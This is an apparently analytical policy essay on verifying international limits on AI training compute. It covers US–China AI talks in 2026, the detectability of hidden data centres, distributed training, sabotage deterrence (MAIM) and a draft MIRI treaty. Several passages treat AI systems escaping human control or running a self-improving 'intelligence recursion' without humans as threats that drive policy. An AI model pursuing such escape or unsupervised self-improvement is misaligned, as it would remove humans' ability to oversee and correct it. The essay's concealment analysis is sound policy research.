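A better reply is that an AI system that escapes control, unlike a nuclear weapon, threatens the country that built it as well as its enemy. A government that believed this would give up much less by accepting a limit than the history of arms control suggests. In the earlier formula, its gain from cheating, *G*, would be small or even negative. It would want inspections mainly to ensure that its rival did not cause a disaster by mistake.

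The reply works only if both governments hold that belief about systems they have not yet built. If one of them thinks it can control what it builds, the historical pattern still applies to it. Verification cannot change this, because it only shows each side whether the other is complying. The lack of precedents is therefore good evidence against an agreement under present beliefs, but weaker evidence about what the two governments would do after a serious accident. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union began cooperating fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

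### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published almost the same text but used different terms for AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese State Council using "AI".

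The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to reporting. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what type of incident would justify using it and what notice each side owes the other. A government that caused an accident could decide for itself whether to call. By contrast, if a government declared its chips, the other side could compare the declaration with what inspectors found.

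Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans contain no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

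Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

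This is the most substantive rule the two countries have agreed on, and among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years of work. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether an officer would approve its next attack, and an army could change the software after the inspector left.

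The two leaders also disagreed in Shenzhen about how far cooperation should go. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's call did not necessarily include inspections. *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry will continue the bilateral dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. No further AI session seems to have taken place by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

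The two countries have therefore not started on any of the steps that mutual inspection requires, such as setting a limit to verify, declaring their chips or giving each other the right to visit data centres. The talks about testing could still lead to something practical. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and exercises in which experts try to defeat the proposed devices. The two governments could try both on a few hundred ordinary chips running a public model, which would not put either side's secrets at risk.

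China would have more reason to accept inspections if it got something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace blanket export bans with checks on how buyers use their chips, which would give China more compute and American companies more revenue. This offer may be losing value. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under license, because China was trying to build its own chips.

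## How small a hidden computing facility can be found

The United States and China could open every declared data centre to each other's inspectors and still keep chips somewhere else. How well mutual inspection works therefore depends on how large a data centre a state could run without others finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine this for sites of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The limit of about 10,000 mentioned earlier, below which sites look like ordinary buildings, applies only to sites that nobody tries to hide. If a state does hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected.

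### Signs of a data centre

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and satellites can photograph the equipment that removes it. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would need cooling normally used for much larger buildings. Smaller sites can use ordinary cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other users in the United States |
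|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of commercial buildings |

Electricity records can help investigators find a hidden data centre, because it draws steady power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. Investigators would also need the power company's cooperation, and an owner with private generators would not appear in its records. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help confirm that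 a suspected underground site exists, but they have to be nearby, so investigators cannot use them to search a whole country.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one open-source project, Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

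Outsiders can study very large sites in detail once they know where to look. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that one Google data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and draws 237 megawatts. But Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* that its search can miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

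### Chips without a known owner

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Few companies make chips, so tracking can start with their sales records.

According to the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them and attribute another 1.1 million to China without naming the owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to hide, but the same chips could be split among a hundred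 sites of 10,000 each.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The large sites that Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of all AI chips. Owners would declare most of the rest, so the search would focus on chips they had concealed or obtained illegally. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because they often leave no formal records.

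The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its plan for an American–Chinese agreement assumes that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute before an agreement began. This estimate assumes competent American enforcement, and the group says it is very uncertain.

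### Deliberate concealment

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studies an extreme case, a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Heat-sensing satellites would probably miss such a site off an open coast. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, which usually means inside the host state's territorial waters.

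Observers would have a better chance of detecting an undersea site during construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site needs. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians can fix a loose connection within hours in a building, but not in a sealed capsule under the sea.

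Teague and colleagues think a state is unlikely to hide chips on the seabed, mainly because it could more easily put them underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Their study therefore offers little reassurance about concealment in general, and Koopmanschap and Barten also call concealment under-investigated.

Even a well-disguised building needs staff and spare parts. At Meta's failure rate, a site with 10,000 chips would be interrupted about every five hours. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip to remain useful even when development is split among small clusters. Neither would help much against a jurisdiction outside the agreement, which would not protect whistleblowers or open its records.

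### What a hidden site could train

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so the length of a training run is

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

For 10,000 chips and 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
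| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

In the earlier example of breakout time, governments needed two weeks to agree on a response and two days to shut the site down. To stop a run, they would have to discover it at least 16 days before it finished. They could not stop a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips even if they discovered it as soon as it started, because it would finish in less than 16 days.

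If such a site instead trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, governments would have about nine months to find it. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, they would have a 61% chance of finding it in time. For 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have only 13 days and a chance of about 4%. By the earlier formula for deterrence, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, a 61% chance would deter cheating if others always act on what they find. It would not deter a government that valued success at 1,000 instead of 10. Construction gives others more time to notice the site, unless the state built it before the agreement began.

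Very long runs make little sense, because a project that started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest worthwhile run:

*T* = 1 / (*g*H + *g*S + *g*I).

The three terms are the logarithmic annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow all three, which would raise the limit to about two years. In two years, 10,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single site of the size Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to rule out could therefore break a ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, but probably not one at 10²⁷ FLOP.

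A developer can cross a threshold without producing a dangerous system. The 300,000 chips in the AI Futures Project's hidden 1.5% could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 97 days, yet the group estimates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage. It would still have to make many further advances, with far less compute for experiments than developers have today. If the group is right, a threshold well below the dangerous level would give governments years to find a violator after the first illegal run. They would have much less time if the threshold were close to that level.

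### Falling compute requirements

The calculations so far hold the compute needed for a dangerous model constant, but better algorithms and data reduce it every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found algorithms becoming two to six times more efficient annually. Estimates that include training after the initial run are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the requirement falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a factor of 16 to 60 based on models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI, where Barnett and Rahman work, wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. All these figures rest on sparse data, and they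 may be too high where developers have trained models to do well on the tests used to compare them.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Sixteen H100s could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in two years, so the requirement would have to fall by a factor of 2,500 for them to be enough. That would take 3.4 years if the requirement fell tenfold a year and 11 years if it halved every year. It would take 19 years with the 50% annual gain in software efficiency that Rahman assumes under a strict treaty.

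Whether such a slowdown is realistic depends on where the gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, which is the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both innovations help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, the transformer was 6 times more efficient than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is of this kind, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow the fall in compute requirements. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for modern models is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which a compute limit would not restrict.

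Developers also improve models after the initial training, for example by rewarding correct answers. A hidden project could start from a published model and skip the initial training, which is the most expensive stage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore forbids further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. A site with 100 H100s could reach that limit in 29 days, and one with 16 could reach it in six months. Epoch AI says there is too little public data to measure how quickly this later training is becoming more efficient.

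Models can also give better answers when they compute for longer, without further training. Barnett warns that governments might then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. But if dangerous results required a lot of computing, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors might already be monitoring those.

### Training across many small sites

A defector might not need to put all its chips in one place. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and then combine their results, so slower connections between the groups are enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that these methods tend to work better as models grow.

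Rahman's simulations suggest that training spread across small sites could exceed every threshold in current laws and proposals, though costs rise steeply with the size of the run. The largest published run trained this way used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the threshold of the lowest proposed ban. Rahman extrapolated the estimates for larger runs from much smaller experiments, and they become especially uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

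Using more sites also makes discovery more likely. If each site has an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance that investigators find at least one is about 10% for ten sites and 63% for a hundred. But small clusters look much alike, so investigators who find one might not be able to prove that it belongs to a network.

MIRI has already changed its draft treaty because of this problem. The original required states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory, because a small cluster needs a lot of memory to train a large model. MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman considers chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work more promising than monitoring internet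 traffic.

### Why lower thresholds require stronger powers

A lower threshold applies to more developers. Epoch AI dates the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025. If trends continue, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many more developers could afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes a hundredth of the compute.

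Enforcers would need different powers to find smaller facilities. They can identify most undisguised sites above 10 megawatts using satellites and sales records, without entering a building. To find 100-kilowatt sites, inspectors would need access to ordinary commercial buildings, electricity accounts and the records of people who resell chips. Barnett also considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and restricting research that makes training more efficient. Governments might enforce such a restriction by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

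Preventing the training of a dangerous model requires much less intrusive monitoring than containing one that already exists. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If copies of a dangerous model might already exist, enforcers would have to monitor even very small clusters.

Governments could instead exempt small sites and accept some risk of cheating. They made a similar choice about nuclear tests in 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections would be enough to detect secret underground explosions. As War on the Rocks recounts, the number each side proposed reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Exempting AI clusters too small to find would be safe only while those clusters were also too small to train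 a dangerous model.

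## Threats of sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats of sabotage could keep the great powers from racing each other to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would refrain from a bid for dominance because it expected its rivals to disable the project first. A state can make such a threat without the government consent that inspectors need to enter a data centre, and without controlling anything its rival still needs to buy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

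### The argument and its premises

If only one state had superintelligence, it might quickly develop weapons that could disarm its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or to fail. They would begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open attacks on data centres or other assets. The main danger sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

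The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. If a nuclear first strike has an up-front cost *I*, succeeds with probability *π* and otherwise brings retaliation that costs *D*, it pays only when the prize *V* is large enough:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

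With *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to exceed 9,100. The paper assumes that nobody could retaliate against the winner of a race to advanced AI, so this restraint would be missing. Under MAIM, the punishment comes earlier, while the leader is still vulnerable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

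The threat of sabotage works only if a rival notices the project in time, is able to disable it and is willing to try. The rival will not try if the target is likely to respond by starting a war. If the three conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, sabotage stops the project only 51% of the time. Each chance would have to be about 99% to reach the 97% needed against the government that valued success at 1,000.

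Even those figures assume that a state loses 30 if its bid fails. Hendrycks and Khoja quote three RAND researchers who object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. On that view, the extra loss from trying and failing is little more than the money spent. If the gain is 10 and the loss falls from 30 to 2, the chance of being stopped has to rise from 25% to 83% to deter the state.

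Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the rival would escalate if the state persisted, and that the state would also have to spend heavily to protect its project. But according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a threat strong enough to deter would probably have to extend to assets unrelated to AI, which makes war more likely.

### Seeing the project in time

Satellites and sales records can reveal large data centres, but much less about what researchers have discovered. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold also worries about false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

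False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, because most large projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose a government watches 50 projects, one of which is such a bid. Its analysts recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake 5% of the other projects for one. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so 73% of alarms would be false. Under MAIM in its simplest form, an alarm may lead to an attack rather than the visit it would prompt under a treaty with inspections.

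The time available to act depends on how fast a recursion goes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, while Arnold cites a scenario in which the decisive advance takes days or less. MAIM has an advantage because a single government can decide faster than a group. If it needs two days to decide instead of two weeks, the 17-day response in the earlier example shrinks to five days, which is fast enough for a recursion that takes months but too slow for one that takes three days.

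Critics also doubt that anyone could say which advance in AI should trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fleet of AI systems doing research without human involvement is a clear enough line, and that vague lines can deter too. They note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying a threshold, and that nobody has brought down the American power grid.

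MIRI objects that this line comes very late, since a company could switch almost overnight from letting AI write its software to letting AI run its research. MIRI would draw the line at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can observe. This seems better for a threat that depends on observation from a distance. But it would expose ordinary commercial data centres to attack long before anybody had built a dangerous system, and fewer governments would consider such an attack legitimate.

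### Whether sabotage would stop it

Hendrycks and Khoja consider current AI projects easy to disrupt because they depend on enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains and on laboratories with weak security. But Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The large sites that Epoch AI has located hold only a small share of the world's AI chips, so destroying all these sites would still leave most chips intact.

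Developers can also recover by going back to the last good checkpoint. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both projects continued at a slower pace. The exercises were few and are weak evidence, but simple arithmetic also suggests that a project can survive repeated sabotage. If a project needs 12 months of work and an attack destroys three months of progress every four months, it still finishes, after 36 months. It never finishes if each attack destroys at least as much progress as the project makes between attacks, but causing that much damage becomes harder once the target has learned from earlier attacks.

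Developers who expect attacks can disperse their chips or fortify their buildings. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. It concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They hope to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a verification-based system. By that standard, a delay succeeds if states use the time to negotiate.

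### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with very uneven results.

| Attack | What happened afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Iraq started a much larger secret enrichment programme | Disputed; the attack may have strengthened Iraq's efforts |
| An American-led coalition bombed Iraq, 1991 | UN inspectors found and dismantled many sites that the bombers had missed | Small from the bombing alone |
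| Israel bombed a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Syria is not known to have built another | Apparently permanent |
| The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, about 2009–2010 | Iran replaced them and expanded enrichment | 18 months to two years according to American officials; less according to some experts |
| Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites, June 2025 | International inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was | A few months in an early American intelligence assessment; one to two years according to the Pentagon |

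Syria is the clearest success. It had a single reactor, probably built with North Korean help, and could not easily replace it. Iraq and Iran had their own scientists and more than one way to continue. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A great power's AI industry has far more sites than Iran's enrichment programme had.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme run from a few months to two years. A delay that is short for a nuclear programme could matter more in AI. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to the American project would have erased its lead. It would not have enforced a limit, because China could have kept going after catching up, unless the United States then sabotaged the Chinese project in turn.

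Iraq's programme ended because inspectors stayed in the country after its defeat, with the right to search sites and destroy what they found. The coalition had not known where to bomb, and anyone trying to sabotage a hidden AI project would have the same problem.

All the states in the table lacked nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea of a strike in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal. Neither government went ahead. The record therefore supports the idea that states will attack a weaker country's programme, but it contains no attack on the central project of a nuclear-armed great power, which is the kind of case MAIM relies on.

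### Escalation between nuclear powers

A government considering sabotage would have to weigh the danger from a rival's AI against the danger of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking. One of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments can also be used against their position, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the American power grid from cyberattack, it should help protect American AI projects too.

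Covert sabotage carries less risk because the target may not know whom to blame. Karl Mueller, another of the RAND critics, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can itself deter. That is true of the general risk, but a developer that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault does not learn that it has crossed someone's red line.

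The fear of sabotage could itself start a conflict. If each side expects to be attacked once it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Mazarr quotes the RAND critics' warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair reply to people who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to people who propose a treaty with inspections, because a suspicious government could then request an inspection before resorting to an attack.

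The underlying disagreement is about how much danger a rival's AI poses. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power will remain unreliable even with advanced AI, because the defender can hide and move its weapons and nobody can test the attack beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a state that loses the AI race keeps its nuclear deterrent and has much less reason to sabotage the winner. Mueller adds that China might be content to follow closely and copy American advances, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. A state's decision to sabotage depends more on how much danger it believes it faces than on the actual danger, and Mazarr sees no sign so far that either government expects a sudden, decisive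 defeat.

### States that cannot hit back

MAIM involves almost no centralisation. It needs no international body, vote or common budget, and in its simplest form no treaty. Each great power decides for itself which projects are dangerous, whether one exists and what to do about it. Because nobody has promised to report, admit inspectors or stop when told to, great powers can enforce the limit only by damaging a project against its owner's will. The least centralised design therefore relies on a great deal of spying and on forcible disablement, one of the most severe of the six powers.

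The threat of sabotage is not mutual for a small state, which cannot disable an American or Chinese project and has little means of deterring an attack on its own project. Mueller observes that states weaker than their rivals have trouble defending themselves, and the same weakness limits their ability to threaten retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues include "small pariah states" among the rogue actors that they say the great powers should keep from getting dangerous AI.

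Threats would probably enforce a limit best against such states. These states have fewer data centres, they would struggle to replace imported chips, and attacking them carries less risk of nuclear war. They would also have no say over the red lines and nobody to appeal to after a mistaken attack. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, most attacks would be mistaken. A great power could also call a commercial competitor's data centre dangerous, and no outside body would examine the evidence.

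A small state could seek protection from a great power, hide its chips or acquire nuclear weapons. All three would make enforcement harder. A state that rents its land to foreign data centres has a different problem, since a rival might attack a project that the state hosts but neither owns nor controls.

Some larger states might also act out of weakness. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument for general readers, Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first. They think such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia's nuclear arsenal makes that threat serious, so an understanding between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out a state with the motive and the means to attack.

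### What supporters would add

Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement. They want the great powers to discuss their red lines and revise them as AI changes. Governments would also explain their escalation ladders, the order in which they would move from mild sabotage to severe attacks, so that a target could back down early and not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

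Neither side would fortify its AI projects in ways that the other might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. Building data centres far from cities would reduce the number of people an attack might kill. But it is hard to leave projects exposed to a rival's attack while protecting them from thieves and terrorists, and private companies would have to accept the risk to their property.

Shared monitoring would do the most to reduce false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues also propose joint off-switches. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand such measures. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it could detect only with the inspections it is demanding. MIRI may overstate the problem, since satellites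 and spies already provide some information about large sites. A hotline would cost little by comparison, and the US–China incident channel could become one if the two governments agreed when to use it.

Several critics would instead reduce the danger of war by making sabotage harder or less likely. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make rivals less fearful, for example by writing respect for national sovereignty into the specifications for its models. These measures might keep the peace better than MAIM does, but they would not enforce an AI limit. A state could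 train whatever it likes if its project were well protected and its rivals had promised not to attack it.

If the two powers adopted the full list of additions, they would have agreed limits, inspections and a known sequence of penalties, which is most of a treaty. Each would still decide on its own whether the other had violated the limits, and other states would be subject to red lines they had never accepted.

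## A treaty led by the United States and China that covers non-members

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty's limits, inspections and penalties would apply to every state, including those that never joined, and members could use force against states that refused to stop.

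### What the draft forbids

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 larger models. People could keep using these models but not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. An international technical body could grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

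Members would also bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. The treaty text gives members 120 days to finish this consolidation, but the accompanying timetable is slower. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest could take two years, so many governments would miss the legal deadline without trying to cheat.

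Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, as described earlier. Members could sell each other chips fairly freely. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Inside the data centres, inspectors would use the same methods as in mutual inspection.

A cap on training would not stop better algorithms from making small runs more powerful, so the draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and better designs or manufacturing methods for AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they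 work and place auditors in former AI companies.

If members suspected an undeclared site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, much less than the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. No member would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

### Who decides

An Executive Council governs the coalition. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council coordinates inspections and maintains the technical rules. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that members must declare and the limits on research.

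| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency | Head of the technical body; either council member can veto |
| Keep the change for longer | Council, by consensus |
| Approve a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector, who must both agree |
| Order a challenge inspection | Council, by consensus |
| Find a violation and call for sanctions | Council, by consensus |
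| Impose sanctions | Each state |
| Attack a forbidden project | Any member with credible evidence; the council reviews the attack afterwards |
| Amend the treaty | Council, by consensus |

The council cannot order an inspection of either of its own members without that member's consent, so China could block the inspection of a suspicious building that American intelligence had found there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, only a large majority of its council can stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues rely instead on permanent inspectors at declared data centres and on the two countries' own intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learns. These may be enough to raise a suspicion about an undeclared building, but not to confirm or dismiss it.

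A member needs the consent of both governments to inspect a suspected site, but it may attack one without that consent if it considers the attack necessary and proportionate. The council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

### A state that stays out

Suppose a state outside the coalition owns 5,000 H100s and plans a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 58 days at the speed assumed earlier. Members would already refuse to sell it AI chips and chipmaking machines. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell it ordinary processors made at 28 nanometres or finer, which include those in most phones and computers. The state could still rent monitored computing power from members, unless the coalition decided to stop that too.

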